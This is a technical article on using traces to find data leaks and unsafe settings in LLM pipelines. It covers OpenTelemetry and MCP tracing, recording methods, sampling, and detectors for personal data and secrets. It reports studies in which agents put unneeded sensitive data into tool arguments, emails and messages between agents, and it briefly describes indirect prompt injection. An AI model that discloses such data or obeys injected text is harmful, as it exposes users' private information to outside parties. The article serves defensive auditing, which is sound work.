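# Tracing and analytics for finding data leaks and unsafe configurations in LLM pipelines

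## LLM pipelines, their traces, and the faults a security reviewer looks for

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Customer products built on one, such as support assistants and coding tools, usually combine the model with other software that fetches documents, calls outside services, keeps notes between conversations and delivers an answer. This chain of components is an LLM pipeline. A trace is the linked record of all the steps a pipeline took for one request. Developers mostly collect traces to find slow or broken steps. Security reviewers read them to find data that went where it should not have, and settings that allow such leaks.

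### The parts of a pipeline and the boundaries between them

In prompt assembly, the first stage, the pipeline's code puts together the text that the model will read. This text includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation and anything else the developer chose to add. Part of it comes from retrieval, in which a retriever turns the user's question into a list of numbers, looks for stored passages whose own lists are close to it, and adds those passages to the prompt. In the model call, the pipeline sends the prompt to a model, often on another company's servers, and gets text back.

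That text may be an answer or a request to run a tool, which is a function such as a database lookup or an email sender, with arguments that the model has filled in. Ordinary code runs the tool and puts the result into the prompt for the next model call. Memory carries material between steps and, in some products, between conversations. Output is what the pipeline finally delivers.

Many pipelines go through the middle of this chain more than once. *SoK*, a survey of attacks by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), describes a loop of planning, selecting a tool, running it and updating the state, which repeats until the system reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. People call this kind of pipeline an agent. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) cites a range of 5 to 20 tool calls for a single user request.

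A trust boundary is where data passes to a party with different permissions or obligations. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that the receiving party may have to treat incoming data as untrusted and check it, and that some data should not cross the boundary at all. Every part of an LLM pipeline touches at least one trust boundary.

| Part | What crosses | Trust boundary |
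|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | The user's message and files join the operator's instructions | User and operator |
| Retrieval | Stored passages enter the prompt | Outside authors and operator; one customer's files and another's |
| Model call | The whole prompt goes out, text comes back | Operator and model provider |
| Tool call | Arguments go out, results come back | Operator and the company that runs the tool |
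| Memory | Text from one session enters a later one | One session or user and the next |
| Output | The answer goes out | Operator and reader |

A web page or email that enters the pipeline can contain a sentence addressed to the model, and the model may follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Dehghantanha therefore treats content from untrusted sources as hostile, and the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other code must check before anything runs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, sets a yes-or-no question for each boundary, such as whether a piece of text is safe to place among trusted instructions.

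Data leaving the pipeline can reach people who should not see it. Li and Xu call the boundary between agent and tool "semi-trusted" because the pipeline's operator chose the tool, but somebody else runs it under their own data policies. The boundary between two customers' files is easier to overlook because it is inside one company's database. A retriever that searches only for similar passages does not check who is asking, and Dehghantanha warns that without access control it may return documents the user has no right to see.

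### Spans, traces, logs and metrics

Most tracing vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software emits records of what it does. A span is the record of one step. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, it holds a name, start and end times, its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent span, which records the larger step that contains it. The first span, called the root, has no parent and covers the whole request. A span also carries attributes, which are named values such as the model used or the tool called. A trace consists of all the spans that share a trace identifier, arranged by parent.

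A parent link records that one step belongs to another, but not which words from one step's result ended up in a later step's input. When investigating a leak, that is often what a reviewer most wants to know.

A log is a timestamped message. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* notes that a log message need not belong to any particular user request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. If a pipeline has a tool that sends email, a metric can show that the tool ran 4,000 times yesterday and failed eight times, and a log can show that it ran at 14:02:07 and succeeded. Only a trace connects that email to the customer whose question prompted it and to the documents the retriever fetched a few seconds earlier.

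Traces differ from logs more in how their records are linked than in what the records contain. OpenTelemetry describes a trace as a collection of structured logs with context and hierarchy added. A team that writes a request identifier on every log line already has much of what a trace offers.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists what is worth recording for agents: instructions, retrieval queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations, messages between agents and final responses. Some operators store the text of all these, while others store only metadata, such as the name of the tool and how long it took. With only metadata, a reviewer can tell that an agent sent an email but not what the email contained.

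### Data leaks and unsafe configurations

A data leak occurs when an attack or accident lets data reach a person, system or place that is not permitted to hold it. Standard definitions differ in scope. The IADC Lexicon's *Data Leakage*, which takes its wording from a US government cybersecurity glossary, describes disclosure to a party "usually outside the organization". *Privacy Breach*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is wider and covers an authorised user who accesses data for an unauthorised purpose. The wider definition suits LLM pipelines better because an assistant can leak data within an organisation, for example by showing one department's personnel files to another.

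Whether data may be shared depends on the context as well as on the data itself. A diagnosis belongs in a medical claim but not in a query to a weather service. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the idea that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its setting. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether something leaked, and also needs a statement of who may hold which information.

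An unsafe configuration is a setting, permission or default that makes a leak or an unauthorised action possible. One of NIST's definitions of *misconfiguration* covers a setting that breaks a configuration policy or one that "permits or causes unintended behavior" affecting security. The second kind matters here because many teams have no written policy for their retrievers or email tools, so a setting can be dangerous without breaking any rule.

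A leak is an event, while an unsafe configuration is a condition that exists whether or not anyone makes a request. Suppose a developer changes an email tool on Monday so that it can write to any address. The configuration is unsafe from then on, but the leak happens on Thursday, when a request sends a customer's letter to a stranger. A reviewer who read every trace from Tuesday and Wednesday would have found only letters to the right people.

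*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the gap between the sources a user has authorised an agent to use and the sources the agent can reach. For example, a user asks an agent to return a purchase and supplies the item, the date and the reason. The user's logged-in account also holds an order history and payment details. When the shop's form asks for something the user did not supply, the agent may find it in the account and submit it, along with other information it came across while looking. The open account is the condition that makes this submission event possible.

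The average rate of unauthorised disclosure across three agent frameworks and six models was about 37%, with no injected instructions. The study's design raised that figure because the website's guidance text encouraged agents to fill in more than the task needed, and Cheong and colleagues counted every optional field as unauthorised.

OpenTelemetry's specification calls a distributed trace "a set of events", so a setting appears directly in a trace only if some step used it or a developer recorded its value in an attribute. Clean traces are therefore weak evidence of a safe configuration, especially when few requests involved the setting. The same request can also produce a different result when repeated. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that leakage rose by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the agent, when they gave agents each of 936 office tasks five times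 instead of once.

### Why a correct answer can hide a leak

A pipeline can answer the user correctly and still leak data through a by-product of the work, such as an argument passed to a tool. *ToolMinimize* gives an example in which a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and street address, although the service needed only the name of the city. The forecast is correct, but the company that runs the service now has good reason to think that the user has cancer.

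Li and Xu gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) 20 everyday requests of this sort and found at least one unnecessary sensitive item in 81% to 88% of the tool calls. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate to between 36% and 76%. The sample is small, every request contained personal information by design, and the models date from 2024, so the exact rates do not apply to current systems.

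Guo and colleagues tested newer models and found the same behaviour. In one run, a human-resources employee asked an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. The agent found the candidate's background-check record among the documents and included sensitive details that the update did not need. Over single runs, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each in its maker's own agent software. The benchmark is a stress test, with tasks reworded in ways that tend to draw out extra detail, for instance by requesting a self-contained briefing, though never the protected information itself. The results show that capable agents leak while doing ordinary work, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use.

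In such cases, the trace shows no error. Each span has a status, and in OpenTelemetry the default, "Unset", means the step finished without an error. A step that emails the wrong person finishes without an error if the mail server accepts the message.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tried to measure how much a reviewer misses by reading only the final answers of systems in which one agent coordinates and another carries out subtasks. In 2,076 of 4,979 traces (41.7%), the final answer was clean, but messages between the agents or their shared memory contained sensitive fields that the task did not require. That figure is a share of all traces, although the paper presents it as the share of violations that an audit of answers alone would miss. Since 68.9% of the traces leaked somewhere, such an audit would have passed about 60% of the leaking ones. Attackers did not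 cause the leaks, since the rates were much the same in the half of the benchmark without any attack.

An operator could reasonably object to that result because the benchmark counts a message from one agent to another as a leak even when the same company runs both, and the operator's two agents may both be allowed to hold a patient's record. The benchmark is also strict about which data a task needs. The typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish internal exposure, where an agent merely processes data, from leakage across a trust boundary, and they distinguish both from actual harm.

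A smaller test in the same paper is more convincing. It used 100 scenarios for each of five models, and in over 65% of scenarios sensitive data went into tool inputs or system logs but did not appear in the answer. Tool inputs often go to another company. These models also date from 2024.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) lists retrieved evidence, structured outputs, tool-call arguments and tool results as places a reviewer should look besides the answer. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified, so someone has to read the steps.

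### An invented example: the insurer's assistant

The following case is invented. Ms Adler, a customer of an insurance company, asks its support assistant whether the company has approved her water damage claim, and asks for the decision by email. The assistant correctly replies that the company has, and the email arrives. None of the seven spans in the trace has an error status.

| Span | Parent | Time (seconds) | Step | What happened |
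|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | none | 0.0–6.1 | Request | Ms Adler asks about her claim |
| S2 | S1 | 0.1–0.4 | Retrieval | Three documents come back: policy terms (D1), a repair firm's letter (D2) and a damage assessor's report (D3) |
| S3 | S1 | 0.4–1.9 | Model call through a router | The model reads the question and the documents and requests `lookup_claim` |
| S4 | S1 | 1.9–2.1 | Tool `lookup_claim` | The claims database returns the decision and the amount |
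| S5 | S1 | 2.1–3.8 | Model call | The model reads the decision and requests `send_email` |
| S6 | S1 | 3.8–4.0 | Tool `send_email` | The email goes to Ms Adler, with a copy to a second address |
| S7 | S1 | 4.0–6.0 | Model call | The model writes the reply that Ms Adler reads |

The router in S3 is an outside service that forwards a model request to one of several inference providers, the companies that run models on their own machines. The insurer keeps its traces in a trace store, a database where its staff can search them. The pipeline has four faults:

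1. In S2, the retriever returned D3, which comes from another customer's file.
2. In S6, the tool copied the email to an address found in D2, the repair firm's letter.
3. The router may choose any provider.
4. The full text of every span goes to a trace store that an outside company runs.

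## How a trace is recorded and which fields a security review needs

The insurer created the seven spans in Ms Adler's trace by adding code, called instrumentation, to its pipeline. A step without instrumentation leaves no span, and nothing in the trace shows that the step is missing.

### From an open span to the trace store

When Ms Adler's question arrives, the instrumentation opens the root span, S1, records the time, and generates two random numbers as the trace and span identifiers. When the retriever starts, the instrumentation opens S2 with the same trace identifier, a new span identifier, and S1 as the parent. Within one program, the trace identifier and parent are easy to find because the tracing library keeps track of which span is open.

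It is harder when the work moves to another program. The caller has to send the identifiers along with its request, and the receiver has to look for them. Most systems use a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), in which a field named `traceparent` holds one line of text. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives this example:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the format version. The trace identifier comes next, followed by the caller's span identifier, and the final `01` means the caller is keeping this trace. A receiver that reads the line opens its own span under the caller's, while one that ignores it starts a new, unconnected trace.

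Suppose the insurer's `lookup_claim` tool runs on a separate server, and the assistant reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. The assistant then puts `traceparent` in `_meta`, a part of each MCP message reserved for data about the message. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that this works both over the web and between programs on one machine, where there are no web headers. An accepted proposal by the MCP project fixed the field's name. Otherwise, some developers might have used `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and servers that check for the short name would have missed it.

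According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's post on its July 2026 revision, a trace can now show a tool call as a single tree, from the host application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls. This requires every party to record spans and send them to the same store, but an outside company that runs a tool server normally does not share its spans.

The `_meta` part can also carry `baggage`, a field for any named values a developer wants to pass downstream. If the insurer puts Ms Adler's customer number there so that every span can include it, the number also goes to each outside tool server that receives the baggage. Tracing can therefore leak data even if nobody opens the trace store.

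While a step runs, the instrumentation sets attributes on its span, such as the name of the tool. When the step ends, the instrumentation adds the end time and status and puts the span in a buffer. Every few seconds the tracing library sends the buffered spans to a collector, a separate program that can remove sensitive values, discard some traces and forward the rest to the trace store. Because a span is sent only after its step ends, a crash leaves the trace incomplete. If the assistant crashes while writing its reply, the store may hold the email step, S6, without the root span it belongs to. If it crashes just after the email goes out, S6 may still be in the buffer and be lost, so the traces would not show that the insurer sent the letter.

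### Recording in the application, at a gateway or in the operating system

Instrumentation inside the application can record anything the application's code can access, including who the customer is and which documents the retriever returned. Some of it comes as ready-made libraries that wrap the functions for calling a model, and developers write the rest by hand. It covers only the programs it has been added to, so an analyst's overnight script that sends claims to a model provider will not appear in any trace if the analyst never instrumented it. An attacker who controls the application can also make it omit spans or write false ones.

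A gateway is an operator-run proxy for model or tool calls. It records every call that passes through it, whatever language the calling program uses, so it would capture calls from the analyst's script if the script used the gateway. A developer with a personal key to the provider can bypass the gateway, but operators can limit this by blocking direct connections to model providers.

Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), requests sent over HTTP carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can record both without parsing the message body. MCP servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match, so a caller cannot label a call as `search_issues` and have a compliant server run something else. A gateway does not record what a tool does on the machine where it runs. For example, it records the model's request to delete a file, and perhaps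 the tool's report that the file is gone, but not the deletion itself.

*AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) describe systems that record traces from the operating system. Both use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the system's kernel after the kernel verifies that they are safe and will finish. *AgentSight* argues that the kernel is the right place to record because both the agent's encrypted conversations with the model and its actions on the machine pass through it.

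*AgentLoupe* attaches to two functions in the encryption libraries OpenSSL and BoringSSL. One receives text just before encryption and the other returns text just after decryption, so the recorder can read both sides of the conversation. It also records system calls, the requests a program makes to start a process, write a file or open a network connection. The kernel program picks out prompts and responses by keyword. When a process starts a new prompt, the kernel assigns a number and attaches it to the text and the related system actions. This lets a reviewer connect a model's answer with the file the agent wrote next, without help from the agent's developers.

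Programs that use a different encryption library, or include their own copy, need a different attachment point, which the operator has to find. If one server process handles a hundred customers at once, the kernel's record also does not show which customer's claim a given line of text concerned. The decrypted text may include the passwords and access tokens that programs send with their requests, which makes the stored recordings especially sensitive.

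| Situation | Inside the application | At a gateway | In the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call goes around the gateway | Recorded if the program has instrumentation | Missed | Recorded on monitored machines |
| Nobody instrumented a script | Missed | Recorded if the script uses the gateway | Recorded on monitored machines |
| Traffic is encrypted | Text available before encryption | Text available, as the gateway decrypts it | Text available only with a hook in the right library |
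| A tool changes a local file | Recorded if the tool has a span | Only the request and the reported result | File write recorded |
| A document belongs to another customer | Recorded if a developer adds the field | Missed unless the application sends the field | Missed |

For an assistant like the insurer's, application instrumentation matters most, because the other two methods cannot identify the customer and the document's owner on their own. Gateway records help find calls missing from the application's traces. Kernel recording is more useful for coding agents, which run shell commands and scripts that nobody instrumented.

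### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions that standardize the names of fields in a trace. Without them, one library might store a model's name under `model` and another under `llm`, and a reviewer would have to search for both. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that older tracing had standard spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent.

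OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, retrieval and tools. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking one, and running a workflow. Most attribute names begin with `gen_ai`. Each attribute has a requirement level, and a library should leave out "Opt-In" attributes unless the operator asks for them.

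| Span | Main attributes without opting in | Attributes that need opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call, such as `chat` | Provider, model requested, model that answered, server address, token counts, conversation identifier | Instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| `retrieval` | Identifier of the data source, server address | Query text, identifiers and scores of the documents |
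| `execute_tool` | Tool name, type and description, identifier of the call | Arguments, result |
| `invoke_agent` | Agent name, identifier and version, conversation identifier | Messages |

With these defaults, Ms Adler's trace would look harmless. S2 would show that the assistant searched the claims archive, but not that the search returned D3, the report from another customer's file. S6 would show that `send_email` ran successfully, but not the second address.

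With the router in S3, a span can record `openai` as the provider when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry warns that `gen_ai.provider.name` reflects the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider, since many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. By convention, `server.address` should contain the address behind any proxy, but only "if it's available", and the insurer's code may have only the router's address.

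MCP has its own tracing conventions, which use one span for the client's side of a call and another for the server's. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four attributes: the method, the protocol version, the session identifier, and the address of any resource the client reads. A reviewer can use an address such as `file:///home/user/documents/report.pdf` to identify the document the pipeline opened, although file names can be sensitive too.

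The MCP session identifier is becoming less useful. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the protocol's July 2026 revision removed the HTTP header that carried it. Each request now includes its own version and identity information, so a search that groups tool calls by MCP session may miss calls to servers that have adopted the revision.

These conventions are unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. Their status is "Development", so names can still change. In the table for model calls, only the error type and the server's address and port are marked stable.

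Libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions should keep using the old field names until an operator opts in to the new ones with the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. Two teams in one company can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's advice and still store the same data under different names.

Some libraries first used their own field names. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* is a complaint on the forum of the software company Vercel that its AI toolkit stored prompts under `ai.prompt.messages` instead of `gen_ai.input.messages`, so other companies' tools could not find them without an adapter. Vercel's later release *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0* added support for the standard names. A security rule that searches `gen_ai.input.messages` for policy numbers finds nothing in traces that use the older name, and a reviewer could mistake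 this for having no leak.

### Why the text of prompts is off by default

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and answers unless an operator opts in, because they are sensitive and often large, storing them costs money, and regulations may restrict storage. Engineers who are allowed to see response times are also not always allowed to read customers' letters.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to capture the text for operators who need it. They can put it directly on the spans, which the specification describes as best suited to cases such as testing before release, or to stores that meet the privacy rules. Or they can put it in separate storage and leave only a reference on the span, which the specification recommends for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic. An engineer can then open a trace without being able to read what the customer wrote. The specification does not yet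 define a format for the reference (that part is marked "TODO"), so each operator has to invent one.

The fourth fault in the insurer's pipeline was that it sends full text to a trace store run by an outside company. Turning off content capture would remove that fault but make the first two much harder to find. The insurer could instead record only the fields a reviewer needs. To find the first fault, a reviewer needs the document identifiers, and `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` needs to hold only an identifier and a score for each document. For the second, the insurer could record the number of recipients and whether each address belongs to the customer, and leave out the body of the email.

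Such derived fields work only for faults that somebody anticipated. An operator who never expected a model to put a diagnosis into a weather query will not have built a field to detect that, and a reviewer who can't read the query's text will probably never find the diagnosis.

### The fields a security review needs

The conventions grew out of developers' need to know which model was slow and how many tokens it used. In the edition published before the June 2026 move, OpenTelemetry's attribute tables for model, retrieval and tool spans had no field for the user, the tenant (one of several customer organisations sharing a system), a document's access label, the credential used for a tool call, the prompt version or the decision of a guardrail (a check that can block or change a prompt, a tool call or an answer). Operators can borrow `user.id` from OpenTelemetry's general conventions.

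| Field | Question it answers | Standard or added |
|---|---|---|
| User and tenant identity | For whom was the pipeline working, and whose data could it properly use? | Operator adds it |
| Document identifiers | Which documents entered the prompt? | Standard, opt-in |
| Document access labels | Could this user see those documents at that moment? | Operator adds them |
| Tool arguments | What data went to the tool, and what did the model ask it to do? | Standard, opt-in |
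| Credential used by the tool | With whose permissions did the tool act? | Operator adds an identifier, never the secret itself |
| Endpoint reached | Which company received the data? | Standard, but may show only a router |
| Prompt and configuration versions | Which instructions and settings were in force? | Operator adds them; the standard agent version covers part |
| Guardrail decisions | Did a check examine this step, and with what result? | Operator adds them |

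A reviewer of S2 needs all of the first three fields to see that the customer was Ms Adler, that the retriever returned D3, and that D3 belonged to someone else. The span should record the access label as it was when the retriever ran. If the insurer corrects D3's permissions on Friday, a reviewer who looks them up the following week will find nothing wrong.

A tool's credential shows what the tool could have done. If `lookup_claim` used a token that opens only Ms Adler's claims, a wrong claim number would have produced an error. If it used a service account that can read every claim, only the model's choice of argument and any checks in the tool's code could have kept Ms Adler from seeing her neighbours' files. The two calls look identical in a trace that leaves out the credential.

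When a router reports which provider handled a request, the insurer can copy that name into a separate attribute. The attribute's accuracy then depends on the router's report, but this is still better than a provider name inferred by the instrumentation from the request format.

Recording the prompt and configuration versions lets a reviewer find the requests affected by a known mistake. If someone loosened the email tool's settings on Monday, the reviewer can check every span with the new version number first.

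Operators should record guardrail decisions even when the guardrail lets a step through. If a trace stores only decisions to block, an email that the guardrail approved looks the same as one it never examined.

Several vendors have begun to fill these gaps with their own fields. TurboMCP, a toolkit for building MCP software, defines identifiers for the tenant and the user. Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference* lists fields for the user and for the agent that started a tool call. It also lists a field that marks when a guardrail blocked a call and returned a made-up result to the agent. Without that mark, a reviewer could mistake the made-up result for proof that the action took place.

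Waxell also stores a hash of each tool call's arguments, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The company presents it as a way to detect later changes to the record. It will catch accidental damage, but someone who can edit the stored arguments can probably replace the hash too, and the operator would then need a separate copy of the original hash to detect the edit. A hash also doesn't fully hide short values, because anyone who suspects that an argument was a particular phone number can hash that number in the same form and compare.

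### Where traces break

A queue is a common place to lose the connection between steps. One component leaves a message and another collects it later, perhaps on a different machine. The first has to write `traceparent` into the message and the second has to read it. If either fails, the second component starts a new trace.

Suppose `send_email` only queues emails, and a mail worker sends them at night. S6 would end after 0.2 seconds with no error, before any email is sent. If the worker adds a recipient from an old distribution list, that recipient appears only in the worker's trace, which doesn't start with the customer's question. OpenTelemetry provides span links to connect spans in different traces for such cases, but a developer has to add them.

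Sub-agents cause similar breaks when a main agent starts them as separate programs. Wang stresses that agent spans appear only if the framework or other instrumentation emits them. Without that, the main agent's trace may contain one span for "research the customer's claim" and none for the sub-agent's thirty tool calls. When the sub-agent is another company's service, the operator usually gets only the request and the answer.

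An assistant may save a note to memory in March and use it in June, with no parent link connecting the two requests. The `gen_ai.conversation.id` attribute joins requests only within one conversation, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have to set it. To follow a note from one conversation to another, an operator can store the ID of the trace that wrote the note alongside it, then copy that ID onto the span that later reads the note.

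Tool calls can also be missing from the trace of a single program, because automatic instrumentation does not cover all the code that runs tools. OpenTelemetry asks developers to instrument the remaining tools by hand. If they forget, the trace contains a model's request to send an email and a later model response reporting success, but no record of the email being sent.

A trace can contain every span and still be missing text. OpenTelemetry lets instrumentation truncate messages because trace stores often limit the size of an attribute. *AgentLoupe* caps each captured record at about 128 KiB, so a longer block of text passed to the encryption library in one piece could lose its end. Retrieved documents and tool results often make up the later part of a long prompt, so a search for personal data can miss a leaked record that was in the truncated text. Storing the original length next to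 the text takes very little space and lets a reviewer see which search results are unreliable.

### Sampling and the chance of keeping a leak

A busy pipeline can produce millions of traces a day, and many operators store only a sample. In the simplest method, head sampling, the instrumentation randomly decides whether to keep a trace when the root span opens, and the other components follow that decision. This usually happens before the retriever or any tool runs, so the decision cannot depend on what they do.

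Suppose an operator keeps each trace with probability s, independently of the others, and k traces contain a leak. The chance of dropping any one of them is 1 − s. The chance of dropping all k is (1 − s) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − s)^k. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

If an operator samples 1% of traces and 20 traces contain a leak, the chance of keeping at least one of them is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The leak would have to occur in 299 traces for that chance to reach 95%. To reach 95% with only 20 leaking traces, the operator would need to keep about 14% of all traffic.

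Someone still has to recognise the leak in a sampled trace. If a detector finds half of the leaks in the sampled traces, the effective sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of finding at least one of the 20 drops below 10%.

The formula also holds only if the draws are independent. Some operators keep or drop whole conversations so they can read each one from start to finish. If all 20 leaks happened in one conversation, the chance of keeping any of them would be 1%.

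At a 1% sampling rate, the operator would keep an average of 0.2 of the 20 leaking traces. Even if one happened to be kept and revealed the leak, the operator could not use it to list all the customers affected.

Uniform sampling works well for measuring performance, which is what developers usually use it for. A slow database delays thousands of requests, so a 1% sample is enough to measure the delay. But a leak may affect only 20 requests in a million. Each of those requests matters, and a 1% sample would probably miss them all.

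In tail sampling, the instrumentation records every trace and sends it to the collector, which holds the spans until the trace should be complete and then applies rules to the whole trace to decide whether to keep it. The insurer could keep every trace in which a tool sent data outside the company, a document's owner differed from the customer, a guardrail blocked something, or a model call reached a new address. It could also keep every trace from the first day after a configuration change.

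Such rules can help even when they miss most leaks. Suppose they match only one leaking trace in five, and the operator keeps a random 1% of everything else. Each leaking trace then has a 20.8% chance of being kept, and the chance of keeping at least one of 20 rises from 18% to about 99%. The 99% is optimistic because it assumes the rules miss each leak independently. If one faulty setting caused all 20 leaks, they will probably look alike, and a rule that misses the first may well miss the rest. The random 1% is still worth keeping because it can catch leaks that nobody wrote a rule for and, unlike the traces chosen by rules, gives an unbiased picture of ordinary traffic.

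Tail sampling reduces storage, but the pipeline must still record and send every span, and the collector needs memory to hold unfinished traces. No signal marks a trace as complete, so the collector waits for a set time after the first span arrives, by default 30 seconds in OpenTelemetry's version. If an agent works for an hour and emails a file at the end, the collector will have decided whether to keep the trace long before the email is sent. Operators of such agents need a much longer wait, or a rule that keeps the traces of all long-running tasks from the start.

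Another option is to keep a small record of every request, listing the customer, document identifiers, tools and endpoints, but keep the text for only a sample of requests. The insurer could then list every customer whose request had retrieved D3, even if it had discarded most of the conversations.

OpenTelemetry recommends running the hook that uploads prompts and answers to separate storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. An operator who samples 1% of traces and uploads all text may therefore hold customers' text from the other 99% of traces with no span that points to it. Whoever runs that storage has to protect and delete this text separately, because deleting old traces does not remove it.

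## Detecting personal data and secrets in trace text

An operator that stores trace text soon has more than its staff can read, so a program has to search it first. A detector is a program that flags text resembling personal data or a secret, such as a password or an access key. Its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it flags. A detector that flagged every span would have perfect recall, but staff would still have to read every span.

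### Patterns, key formats and randomness

The simplest detectors match text in a particular format. One for US social security numbers matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, so it also flags any part number or order number in that format.

A checksum removes some of these errors. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, and the Luhn check tests whether it matches. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. But for any first fifteen digits, one of the ten possible last digits will pass, so about one in ten random numbers passes. In a trace store with 50,000 random sixteen-digit order numbers, the check would leave about 5,000 false card numbers.

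Nearby words often help identify personal data more than the value itself does. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern that treats a date as a date of birth only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth". Presidio, an open-source toolkit first developed by Microsoft, has a broader rule that matches any date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested Presidio on 1,124 queries and found that only about 51% of the birth dates it reported were correct. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), Hsu and Berlin would apply checksums only after a detector has analyzed the context. A partly masked card number fails a checksum, but an operator may still want to know about it.

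Many companies issue access keys with a fixed prefix and length, which a scanner can look for. Many detection errors come from the text around the key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested two popular scanners on 400 correctly formatted keys. Gitleaks found 80% of them and TruffleHog found 60%. Eight of sixteen characters that often come straight after a key in source code caused Gitleaks to miss the key. TruffleHog reported an Amazon Web Services key every time the matching secret key accompanied it, and never without it. In a trace, those two values may be on different spans, so a scanner that reads one span at a time could miss them. Broad rules also cause false alerts on real code. *Argus* (2025) counts 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks in ten popular repositories.

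Passwords and many keys have no known format, so some scanners look for randomness instead. They use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. A string of eight identical letters has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and a string of sixteen different characters has 4. The scanner flags strings whose entropy is above a threshold.

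Traces are difficult for this method because they contain many random strings that are not secret. The trace identifier in the `traceparent` example, `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736`, has an entropy of about 3.7, while the weak password `Summer2026` has about 2.9. A scanner with a threshold of 3 would flag the identifier and miss the password.

Scanners have similar trouble with web applications, whose code contains many hashes and build fingerprints. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on a set of 194 real credentials. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alerts. Titus, a more selective scanner, had a precision of 78.4% but found only 20.6% of the credentials.

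### Names, known records and meaning

Named-entity recognition (NER) can detect names even though they have no fixed format. It uses a model trained on labelled text to identify the names of people, places or organisations from the surrounding words, so it can find names that are not on any list. It tends to miss unusual names and to flag ordinary words that resemble names.

Yashwant and colleagues tested this on 100 invented résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. Pattern matching and a search for the applicant's name found 800 of them but missed all 100 referees' names. Adding spaCy, a common NER library, raised recall to 100% and took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with nine seconds for a typical model call. The test setup largely explains the perfect score. Every résumé had the same layout, the referees shared five names between them, and the team had added a rule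 to stop spaCy from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested Presidio, which combines patterns with spaCy, on messier text with abbreviations, typing errors and missing punctuation. Presidio still found every social security number, but its recall for places fell from 72.5% to 45.7%.

Operators often already have the data they want to protect. The insurer, for example, can search its traces for the policy numbers on its own list. To keep the plain values out of the scanner, it can store fingerprints instead. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cuts each secret into overlapping runs of eight characters and stores a hash of each run. It then cuts and hashes the inspected text in the same way and compares the hashes. A match on a rare run is strong evidence, but changing a few characters can prevent a match, and a value shorter than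 eight characters has no run to compare. Fingerprints of numbers also need a secret key in the hash, since a thief could otherwise guess the numbers.

The last kind of detector is a language model used as a judge. It receives a piece of the trace and a description of what to protect, and returns a verdict. The judge in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), for example, gives a leak score from 1 to 10, and the system raises an alert only at 9 or above. Judges can recognise reworded information, but they cost more to run and may confuse similar types of data. If the judge runs on another company's servers, using it discloses the trace to that company.

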